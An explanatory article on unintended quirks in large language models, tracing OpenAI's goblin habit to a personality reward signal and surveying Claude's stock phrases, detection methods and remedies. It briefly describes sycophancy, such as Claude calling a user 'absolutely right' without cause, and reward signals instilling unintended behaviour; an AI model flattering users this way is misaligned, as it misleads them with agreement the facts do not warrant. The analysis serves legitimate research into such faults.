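# Unintended quirks in large AI models, and why developers struggle to detect and remove them

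## What a quirk is, and how models are trained, instructed and monitored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, develop recognisable habits. One model overuses a particular adjective, and another praises nearly every question. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, as the company explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Image generators have habits too, such as adding an unwanted yellow tint to pictures.

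A quirk is a recurring habit in a model's output that its developers did not intend and the task does not call for. Researchers often call verbal quirks tics. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a "recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". An observer has to see the pattern repeatedly, across comparable answers or within a long conversation, to identify it as a tic under this definition.

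Software faults can look like quirks. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to clear old reasoning from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The fault was not in the model, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted when quoting Anthropic's account. The year before, three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Engineers can repair such faults in the surrounding code. A quirk usually sits in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no line of code to correct. A quirk may also be harder to notice, because a bug tends to lower a test score and can be traced to a specific change,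 whereas OpenAI described the goblins as having crept in.

A quirk also doesn't have to make an answer wrong. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. Of the 307 uses they examined in context, only four were defective, for instance because the sentence denied something true. Another 52.8% were correct but unneeded, because nobody had suggested X or the answer had already dealt with it. A Claude model assigned these labels and the researchers then audited them, so the exact shares depend partly on how the model classified the uses. Sycophancy, meaning agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not warrant, is both a habit and an error. Measuring it requires comparing what the model endorsed with what was true, rather than counting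 stock compliments.

A quirk must also be unintended. OpenAI once offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor. The playfulness was intended, but the references to goblins that came with it were a quirk because nobody had asked for them.

### How a habit gets in

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one of them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the habit of emphatic self-correction, points out that a model cannot take back a token it has already produced, the way a human writer can delete a pet phrase before anyone reads it. So any leaning that training has left in the probabilities appears in the text unedited.

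Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. It can also pick up habits from the source text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* attributes part of the self-correction habit to copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages, where that rhetorical figure is associated with reader engagement. The paper argues that this origin is plausible but offers no measurements to support it.

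The evidence is firmer that base models already lean towards some answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories (such as "Name a tree") and found that they agreed heavily, with "oak" making up 95% of the trees. Parikh then examined several open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Given a shortlist of about six popular answers per category, the base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56–68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

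Developers then train the model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People write some of these examples and existing models write others, so one model's mannerisms can pass to another. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on another model's outputs used hesitation words such as "wait" far more often than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

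Parikh found a habit that one model picked up during supervised fine-tuning. When asked only to "Pick a word", the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The base version of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, never gave that word in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, and the two later training stages reduced that to 7% and then 2%. Two smaller open models never gave the word at any stage in 50 tries each. The OLMo result therefore shows that a habit can enter during fine-tuning, but not that this is usual.

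Developers then collect preference data, which records which of two answers a person or a model judged better. They can use this data to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the judges would, or they can train the language model on the pairs directly. If judges even slightly favour a certain phrasing, the data will reflect that preference. Peng and colleagues found "not X, but Y" more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones in two public datasets, and research on "delve" suggests that preference training is a likely cause of models' overuse of single words.

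In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, known as rollouts, and each receives a score. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, in which several reward signals rate every response for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like it and other qualities. An update then makes high-rated responses more likely. Because the score applies to the whole response, a word that happens to appear more often in high-scoring responses becomes more likely too, along with the qualities that earned the score. OpenAI keeps trying new signals because better ones produce better models, though it concedes that "each one has its quirks".

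Output from one stage can also become training data for another. If a developer reuses rollouts as example answers for fine-tuning, the next model can learn to imitate habits that reinforcement learning strengthened in the previous one. This makes it hard to tell where a habit started, especially for outsiders, because the makers of commercial models seldom release intermediate versions. Parikh extends the open-model results to the leading commercial systems by analogy.

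After training, the developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the model reads before the user's message. A prompt that asks for warmth or wit can also make the model use stock phrases. In that case the developer can edit the prompt without changing the model's weights.

### Two kinds of remedy

Output-level control changes a deployed model's output without changing its weights. The simplest form is an instruction added to the system prompt to avoid a word or topic. It can take effect with the next conversation, but it works only if the model follows it, and the underlying tendency remains. A blunter method is a filter, which is separate software that checks the finished text and removes or replaces unwanted content.

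Word bans work by changing the probabilities of tokens, which may be only parts of words. Suppose a developer wants to ban "catatonic", which the model builds from the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antislop* that blocking the first token also blocks every other word that begins with it. Their software instead waits until the whole unwanted phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This deletes the phrase, which the model cannot do itself, but it slows generation.

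In a training-level fix, the developer changes the data or the reward signals and trains the model again. The developer might remove example answers that contain the habit, drop a reward signal that favours it, or add preference pairs in which the answer without the habit is preferred. This can reduce the tendency itself, so the model doesn't need an instruction to suppress it. But the developer needs some idea of the cause, and the fix reaches users only in a new version of the model, whose other behaviour may also have changed. If a new version behaves badly, the developer can also restore the old one, which removes the symptom but leaves the cause to be fixed later.

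### What developers can see

Developers test models before releasing them. OpenAI's tests in 2025 included automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff get a feel for the model, and small trials that give a few users the new version and compare their reactions. The company conceded that such tests can miss changes in tone or style, which often become visible only in real use. Hands-on testers may sense that something is wrong but be unable to say what. The newsletter Interconnects also describes this difficulty, noting that odd models are common in development and that testers can end up doubting their impressions.

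Small tests can also miss rare habits. A habit that appears in one of every 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a test of 1,000 prompts. Over ten million answers in real use, it will appear about 1,000 times.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations cover too little, do not resemble real use, and are generally recognisable as tests. They developed a method at OpenAI in which the company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Staff can then estimate how often an unwanted behaviour will occur, search the new replies for unexpected failures, and repeat the measurements on live traffic after release. The Decoder reported that the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

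Counting how often a habit appears in live traffic gives the most direct evidence of how common it is, but almost nobody outside the developer can do this. User conversations are private, so laboratories usually cannot share them with academics or independent auditors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Outsiders instead write their own prompts or collect user complaints. Complaints can reveal a pattern that nobody specified beforehand, but they seldom include the exact model and prompt. They also don't show the total number of answers, so fifty complaints about a word could reflect a habit in half of all answers or a single screenshot.

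Developers also have to define what they are counting. A program can search a billion answers for "goblin" in an afternoon, but only if someone knows to look for that word. When OpenAI investigated complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, it included the creature words in its check because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them. Developers can't list in advance every word, sentence structure, colour or polite gesture that might become too common, and a test written for one habit won't detect another.

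Researchers have tried to get round this by comparing two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had another language model list the differences between each pair of answers, and grouped the differences that recurred. They found undocumented changes, including a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. The same technique missed a trait in a different model, which its makers had trained to assume that the user was a woman, because the model never expressed that assumption in its answers to those prompts.

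Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a statistical check. One language model describes a difference between the two models being compared, based on a sample of their paired answers. A second must then use that description to tell the two apart on prompts the first did not see. When the researchers used explicit instructions to give one copy of a model a hidden persona, the procedure identified it in every run. A faint habit left by training may be harder to detect. Comparing two models also cannot reveal a habit they share. If nearly every model says "oak", only a comparison with people will show that this is unusual. In the human survey that Parikh used, 31% of people named it first.

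### Measuring a habit

A developer who has settled on a pattern still needs a number that separates overuse from ordinary use. Wu and colleagues propose two. Theirs is a critical review of existing studies, company documents and public discussion as of 1 October 2026, for which they collected no new model responses, so the measures are a protocol for others to try. (An April version, *The Rise of Verbal Tics*, differs from it.)

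Take $N$ responses from one model, in one language and one subject area. The incidence of a pattern $p$ is the share of responses in which it occurs at least once:

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}$$

The term in the sum equals 1 if the pattern occurs in response $i$ and 0 if it does not. For the other measure, a rater reads each response in context and sets $A_{i,p}=1$ if at least one use of the pattern was unnecessary or inappropriate, and $A_{i,p}=0$ otherwise. The contextually unwarranted incidence is then

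$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers from a statistics tutor, the word "significant" appears in 300, and raters find an unneeded use in 12. Its incidence is 0.30 and its unwarranted incidence is 0.012. "Tapestry" appears in only 40 answers but is decoration in 36, so its incidence is 0.04 and its unwarranted incidence is 0.036. A frequency list would rank "significant" far higher, although "tapestry" is used needlessly in three times as many answers. Banning "significant" would fix 12 answers but remove a useful word from 288 others.

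Neither measure counts how often a pattern repeats within a single response, and longer responses give any pattern more chances to appear, so a model that has only become wordier can seem to have acquired a tic. The second measure also depends on human or machine raters, who sometimes disagree, and Wu and colleagues want researchers to publish the level of agreement. Zero is the wrong target, because people use these patterns unnecessarily too. Peng and colleagues applied their test to 33 human uses of "not X, but Y" and found a third of them unneeded.

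## Goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins in its answers. Staff had first counted the mentions in November 2025 but did not consider the result important. A few months later, a newer model mentioned goblins much more often, and staff traced the problem to a reward signal. By then, OpenAI had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, which mentioned them even more.

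### A small rise after GPT-5.1

In November, users complained that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released, was oddly overfamiliar with them. OpenAI staff responded by counting verbal tics in ChatGPT's answers, and they included "goblin" and "gremlin" at a safety researcher's request. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. It hasn't published the underlying rates, but a large percentage increase in a rare word adds very few cases. For example, a rise from 4 answers in every 100,000 to 11 is a 175% increase, but a small test would probably still miss the habit. A tester who did notice a goblin would have had little reason to object, since OpenAI considered a single "little goblin" harmless and even charming.

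Comparing the new model with the older one may also understate how far usage had moved from normal, because the older model may already have overused the words. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit could have started before GPT-5.1 and links to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT had been calling people.

### The return in GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 brought a much larger rise in mentions of goblins, and this time users noticed the word itself. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, pants2 complained that it came up in almost every conversation. One recent chat had mentioned goblins three times in four messages, including a warning about "legal goblins". Barron Roth, a product manager, counted more than 20 unprompted mentions, and the chatbot called a flaw in Roth's code a "classic little goblin", according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That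 OpenAI Had to Intervene*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

These complaints can't show how common the word was, but they prompted some guesses about the cause. One commenter replying to pants2 pointed out that engineers talk of "gremlins in the machine" because the phrase conveys a lot of hidden trouble in a few words, and suggested that the model had learned to favour such metaphors for the same reason. Another suspected that OpenAI had deliberately added a watermark and made it too strong.

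In its own traffic, OpenAI found that creature words were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several optional styles in ChatGPT, each with its own system prompt. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI reported that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

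Those two shares give the rate of mentions per response under Nerdy, compared with the rate in all other traffic:

$$\frac{r_{\text{Nerdy}}}{r_{\text{other}}}=\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78$$

On average, a response under Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The same argument counts against the compact-metaphor theory, under which goblins should appear wherever the model explains something messy.

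Some of the gap may come from users rather than the model. Those who pick a nerdy mentor may ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins are common. The figure also counts mentions rather than answers, so one answer with five goblins counts as much as five answers with one each. Neither effect seems likely to produce a factor of 78, but both could have inflated it.

A chart by OpenAI, whose figures the magazine PC Gamer reported, compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 under each personality.

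| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient | fell | below 1 |
| Professional | fell | below 1 |

These figures help separate the effect of the Nerdy prompt from the effect of training, because both models had a Nerdy personality. If the factor of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and all other traffic changed as the Default personality did, then the gap between Nerdy and the rest was only about threefold under GPT-5.2 (78 × 1.6 ÷ 39.8). Unless OpenAI also rewrote the prompt, something in training must have caused most of the gap that opened between the two versions. OpenAI's staff also suspected training, because goblins had become more common from release to release, and they thought the prompt explained only part of the behavior.

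### The reward audit

OpenAI trains its models to follow personality instructions, and it had built a reward signal to encourage the right style for the Nerdy personality. To find out whether this or any other signal rewarded mentions of goblins, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to help compare the model's reinforcement learning rollouts. They compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither.

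Keeping to the same task matters. A question about folklore will attract goblins, and its answers might also score well for unrelated reasons. Comparing two answers to one question removes that effect. OpenAI hasn't published a formula, but a comparison of this kind can take the following form for a dataset $d$ with a set of tasks $T_d$:

$$\Delta_d=\frac{1}{|T_d|}\sum_{t\in T_d}\left(\bar R_t^{\,\text{creature}}-\bar R_t^{\,\text{none}}\right)$$

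Here $\bar R_t^{\,\text{creature}}$ is the average score of the rollouts for task $t$ that contain a creature word, and $\bar R_t^{\,\text{none}}$ is the average score of those that don't. If $\Delta_d$ is positive, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. For the Nerdy signal, OpenAI found a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets, and no other signal stood out in the same way.

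That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much mentioning a goblin raised the reward. OpenAI hasn't said how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If 21 independent datasets were each equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though somewhat more likely than 1.3% suggests, because staff searched through several signals and reported the one that stood out.

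The extra reward could have been small and still have had a large effect, because reinforcement learning applies it again and again. If each update raised the odds of a goblin by 1%, about 370 updates would multiply them by 40, roughly the rise that OpenAI measured under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. (The 1% is an invented figure. OpenAI has published neither the size of the effect nor the number of updates.)

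It is less clear what the signal rewarded. In its short summary, OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which implies that the word itself earned points. In its longer explanation, OpenAI says it rewarded a playful style, and some of the playful answers happened to contain goblins. The audit fits both descriptions, since an answer with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too.

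Staff could test whether the signal was rewarding the word "goblin" or playfulness in general by replacing only that word with "nuisance" in high-scoring answers and scoring them again. If the scores dropped, the signal was rewarding the word. If they stayed the same, it was rewarding playfulness, and any new signal for playfulness could lead the model to overuse another word. OpenAI reports no such test. It also does not say why the model used goblins in particular, which the forum's idea about engineers' metaphors may still help explain.

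### How goblins spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from traffic without it. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, staff tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. OpenAI found that as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" in samples without it.

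The parallel rise was relative, so it is compatible with the very uneven distribution that OpenAI saw in its traffic. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from one in 100 to one in ten under Nerdy, and from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 elsewhere, both rates would have grown tenfold, but the first would still be 100 times the second.

It is also what one would expect if training had made the word more likely everywhere at once. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. If training adds an amount $\delta$ to the score for "goblin", its probability goes from $p$ to

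$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}}\approx p\,e^{\delta}\quad\text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

The same push therefore multiplies a rare word's probability by nearly the same factor, whether or not the prompt had already made that word more likely. The model uses the same weights for every personality, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not limit the effects of a weight change to the prompt where the reward was given.

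OpenAI also describes a second route, a feedback loop through the data used for later training. Developers reward a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic. Training makes these answers more likely, so the tic appears more often in the model's rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model produce the tic even more readily. Its new rollouts can start the loop again.

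The fourth step removes the link to Nerdy. During reinforcement learning, the goblins are tied to answers written under a particular prompt. If a developer puts those answers into a general set of training examples, perhaps with a different system prompt or none, the next model learns to mention goblins in its normal writing. Preference data can pass on the habit in the same way if judges compare answers that already contain it.

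OpenAI has some evidence for this route. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found that the model had similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The November count had covered only two words, so it missed part of the pattern.

Any large collection of text will contain some goblins, for instance in stories and questions about games. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the goblin examples in its training data were needless, how many came from rewarded rollouts, or how the total compared with the data for an earlier model. It says only that later training can spread a tic, "especially if" developers reuse the outputs. OpenAI has therefore shown that goblins were in the data, but not how much of the habit came from there.

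### GPT-5.5 and the four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins promptly became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. Judging by the traffic shares, total mentions would fall by about 66% if Nerdy's users all switched to other styles and then saw goblins at the ordinary rate. The remaining third came from answers that didn't use the Nerdy prompt, so retiring it couldn't reduce them. The model's weights also stayed the same, so a user who typed in similar instructions might well have got the goblins back.

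OpenAI also made two changes to training. It removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it filtered out training data that contained creature words. A simple calculation shows why it might need both. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers with a needless goblin. Suppose that the next model starts from that share because it learns from those answers, that a filter lets through a fraction $f$ of the bad examples, and that reinforcement learning then multiplies the share by $a$. The next model ends up with

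$$p_{\text{next}}=a\,f\,p$$

With $a=3$ and no filter ($f=1$), a habit that appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers spreads to 27 of every 10,000 after three generations of models. Removing the reward lowers $a$ to 1, which stops the growth but leaves the share at 27 in 10,000. A filter that catches nine in ten of the bad examples cuts the share to a tenth, but if developers use it only once and keep the reward, the share triples again with each new model. Real training mixes many sources of data, so these numbers only illustrate how removing the reward and filtering the data work together.

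Like any word list, the filter can catch legitimate uses of a word and miss creatures that aren't listed. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, as are some uses of "goblin". OpenAI doesn't say whether it deleted every example containing a listed word or only those where the word was unnecessary. Deleting every example would remove some fantasy stories and questions about wildlife.

Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. When employees started testing the model in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn out of keyboard characters and got something closer to a goblin, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts, though it may just have been a poor drawing of a unicorn. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the company's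 traffic data showed another increase in goblins over GPT-5.4.

For Codex, OpenAI resorted to banning mentions of creatures in the model's instructions. Willison (2026) quoted the ban on 28 April from the published instructions for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It exempted only creatures "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. An extract in Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* shows the ban near guidance on matching the model's tone to its personality. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the ban appeared twice in the prompt.

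Outsiders learned of the ban before OpenAI explained its cause. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reasoned that developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without this line. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quoted that inference, and OpenAI's explanation the next day confirmed it.

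The instruction affects only products that include it, so a developer who builds an application on GPT-5.5 with a different prompt gets the model without the ban. OpenAI also published a short command that lets Codex users start the program without the lines that mention goblins. It did not report how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the instruction, so outsiders can't tell how well the model obeyed. ChatGPT users who tried to forbid em dashes had found that the model did not always obey.

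Critics focused on the instruction. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that Andy Berman, chief executive of Runlayer, wrote that OpenAI's fix for a behaviour that had "leaked across every personality" was a system prompt. PC Gamer's writer compared it to a band-aid. That's a fair description of the fix for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it leaves out OpenAI's changes to the reward and the data, which were meant for later models. The behaviour also hadn't spread to every personality, since mentions of goblins decreased with the Efficient and Professional ones.

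### What would settle the cause

OpenAI's explanation depends heavily on goblin mentions having risen in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as showing that "the reward leaked", while OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. The post likens the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips at any cost, though it grants that Bostrom's catastrophe also requires autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources.

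The caution is reasonable because goblins could have become more common both with and without the Nerdy prompt without any transfer between the two. The parallel rise shows only that the cause was not confined to Nerdy answers. Several reward signals act during the same training, and some apply to every answer. If one of these also favoured playful metaphors, even slightly, it would have made goblins more common without the Nerdy prompt too. The audit makes this explanation less likely because the Nerdy signal stood out, but outsiders can't judge how much less likely because OpenAI has not published the results for the other signals.

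The figures for the released models fit the transfer account less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of "goblin" grew about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality but only by a factor of 1.6 under Default. If training had pushed the word up equally in every context, the two increases should have been about the same. The two findings can be reconciled in several ways. The training samples may come from a different period or from a run in which both rates rose only a little, and later training may have suppressed goblins in ordinary answers. Quirky and Friendly were in between, which could also mean that the habit transferred most to prompts that resemble Nerdy. OpenAI hasn't said which of these explanations applies.

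GPT-5.5 was never used with a Nerdy prompt, so such a prompt can't explain why it mentioned goblins. The cause could have been the fine-tuning data, the Nerdy reward if OpenAI was still using it when GPT-5.5's training began, or both.

A controlled experiment on small open models shows that a habit trained under one system prompt does not always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using various system prompts, including the first line of Nerdy's. When they trained a model under only one of these prompts, goblins later appeared in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others, averaged over three training prompts. When they repeated this with models first trained on goblin answers with no system prompt, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%.

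Much of that 68.0% came from the first round of training, which by itself had produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second round therefore added about 22 percentage points under those prompts, compared with almost nothing in a model with no history of goblins. This fits the idea that fine-tuning data contributed to the spread at OpenAI, since further training spread the habit much more in a model that already had it in its ordinary answers. However, Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples that all contained a goblin. OpenAI's models learned under a reward that favoured goblins only on average, and transfer may work differently there.

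The most direct test would be to repeat the same reinforcement learning with and without the Nerdy reward, starting from the same saved copy of a model. OpenAI could run each version several times, because individual runs vary, and count goblins in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. If goblins became more common only in the runs with the reward, the reward caused the spread, but if they increased just as much in both, something else did. Further runs could keep the reward but calculate it from a copy of each answer with the creature replaced by an ordinary noun. If goblins still became more common, they would be a by-product of rewarding playfulness.

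The loop needs a separate test. Staff could fine-tune fresh copies of one model on the rewarded rollouts, leaving mentions of creatures in the data for half of the copies and filtering them out for the rest, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the habit a model can pick up from the data. This would be expensive with a model the size of GPT-5.5, but a smaller one would be enough for a first test.

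### GPT-6

Later models provide some evidence of whether OpenAI's remedies worked. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a prompt to reduce them. The prompt lists "delve", "foster", "leverage" and "genuinely", along with closing labels such as "Bottom Line:" and contrasts with an alternative that the user never raised. It doesn't mention goblins or any other creature, which OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 had named twice.

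This suggests that goblins no longer stood out among the model's habits, but the evidence is weak because the guide gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether use of "goblin" has returned to its level before GPT-5.1. Even if measurements showed a fall, the cause would be uncertain, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, and either change could have produced it.

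## "Genuinely" and "load-bearing" in Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic's Claude models have had a series of stock phrases since 2025, and as complaints about one died down, users began complaining about another. OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward signal, but Anthropic has not publicly traced any of Claude's phrases to a cause. Outsiders have pieced the history together from bug reports, release announcements and the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat apps.

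### "You're absolutely right!"

In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether to delete some code, and the user typed "Yes please". Claude answered that the user was "absolutely right", although an instruction can't be right or wrong. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) credits the bug report about this exchange with making the phrase famous. The technology site The Register covered it in August, and by early September a website was counting how often Claude used the phrase each day.

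On 29 September Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and announced that its training had targeted sycophancy. By the new year, users were complaining about other words. Jadhav concedes that this doesn't prove the release stopped Claude from using the phrase. Even if it did, a model can drop a stock expression of agreement and still agree too readily, so the end of the complaints is weak evidence that Claude became less sycophantic.

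### The word ban for Opus 4.6

Users next complained about "genuinely" and "honestly". Some had noticed "genuinely" in Sonnet 4.5, and the complaints grew in early 2026 with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. Anthropic included the line "Claude avoids saying 'genuinely', 'honestly', or 'straightforward'" in the system prompt for that model's chat version, but users reported that Claude kept using the words.

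Anthropic dropped the ban on the three words ten weeks later, in the system prompt for Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. Willison (2026) described the change in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, after having Claude Code turn Anthropic's archive of prompts into a version history that shows every line added or removed. He presumed that the new model no longer had the habit.

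Another deletion in the same update makes that guess plausible. The old prompt stated that Donald Trump was the president of the United States, because Opus 4.6 would otherwise deny it. Opus 4.7 had learned this in training, so Anthropic could remove the reminder. Anthropic may have removed the word ban for the same reason, or because it decided that the ban did not work well enough to keep. It also used "genuinely" in a new passage of the prompt, telling Claude to ask questions first only when a request is "genuinely unanswerable" without more information.

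Later complaints suggest that Anthropic had not solved the problem. In July 2026 the programmer joladev (2026), in *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing*, was still complaining about Claude's "honest takes". That complaint was about Claude Code, which has its own system prompt, so it doesn't show how the chat version behaved. Anthropic has not published counts of such phrases for either product. An outsider could count them by sending the same few hundred questions to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with and without the banned-word instruction. The results for Opus 4.6 would show how well the instruction worked, and those for Opus 4.7 without it would show whether the new model still needed it.

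### "Load-bearing"

With Opus 4.7, Claude began to favour the term "load-bearing". A load-bearing wall holds up part of a building, but Claude applied the term to functions, assumptions, paragraphs and almost anything else that mattered. A user filed a bug report about it on 26 April, ten days after the release. Another user found that the rate had risen from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in the previous model to 12 in Opus 4.7. At those rates, a programmer who reads 5,000 words of Claude's output a day would go from seeing the term once every four days to six times a day.

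Jadhav calls one person's count "a thin basis for a factor of 24" but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to leave no doubt that the jump happened. That seems right. The count could depend heavily on what the user was working on, because Claude has more reason to use the term when discussing how a program fits together than when fixing a typo. But the difference in tasks would have to be very large to produce a factor of 24 by itself.

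Some users defend "load-bearing" because it conveys that other things would fail if this one were removed, which "important" and "critical" don't. This defence works for an assumption on which a whole argument depends, but not when Claude uses the term for everything. Jadhav makes this point with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should say enough but no more, have evidence for what they say, be relevant and be clear. In Jadhav's view, "You're absolutely right!" breaks the maxim about saying no more than needed, and "load-bearing" breaks the one about clarity, because a metaphor used for everything "no longer distinguishes anything".

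The term also belongs to a wider style that programmers have nicknamed Claudish. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist interviewed in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, describes it as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on", used in very short statements about complicated relationships. Most of the words come from existing technical fields. Software engineers were writing about "seams", places where a program's behaviour can be changed without editing the code there, about twenty years before Claude began using the word. Deng argues that Claude is distinctive in how often it uses such terms and how it combines them. It can also mix jargon from many fields, so even an expert may know only some of the words.

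Complaints about "load-bearing" continued with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Users wrote rules against it in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts, but Jadhav reports that the model kept using the word. A discussion on the forum Hacker News about how to stop Claude from using it reached 229 comments.

Jadhav contrasts these phrases with odd words that Anthropic's staff chose on purpose. While Claude Code is working, it displays a random verb, such as "Flibbertigibbeting", from a list of about 185. The list is part of the program's code, the model doesn't influence which verb appears, and users can replace the list in the settings. Fans have compiled a dictionary of these verbs, and Jadhav knows of no bug report about them.

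The phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude" belongs to both groups. Claude Code adds it to the record of each code change unless the user turns this off in the settings. In several bug reports, users who had turned it off found that the model was typing the phrase itself, presumably because it had learned it from examples or instructions. The setting stopped the software from adding the phrase but didn't affect the model's tendency to write it.

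### Clearer writing in later models

In autumn 2026 the reports became more favourable. The technology publication Every wrote that Fable 5.1, another Claude model, offered Fable 5's performance without its quirks, and praised it for explaining its work in plain language. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and said it communicated better than Opus 5, whose communication had concerned users, according to *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026). Six days later, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) that both 5.5 models write "more clearly than our previous generation of models".

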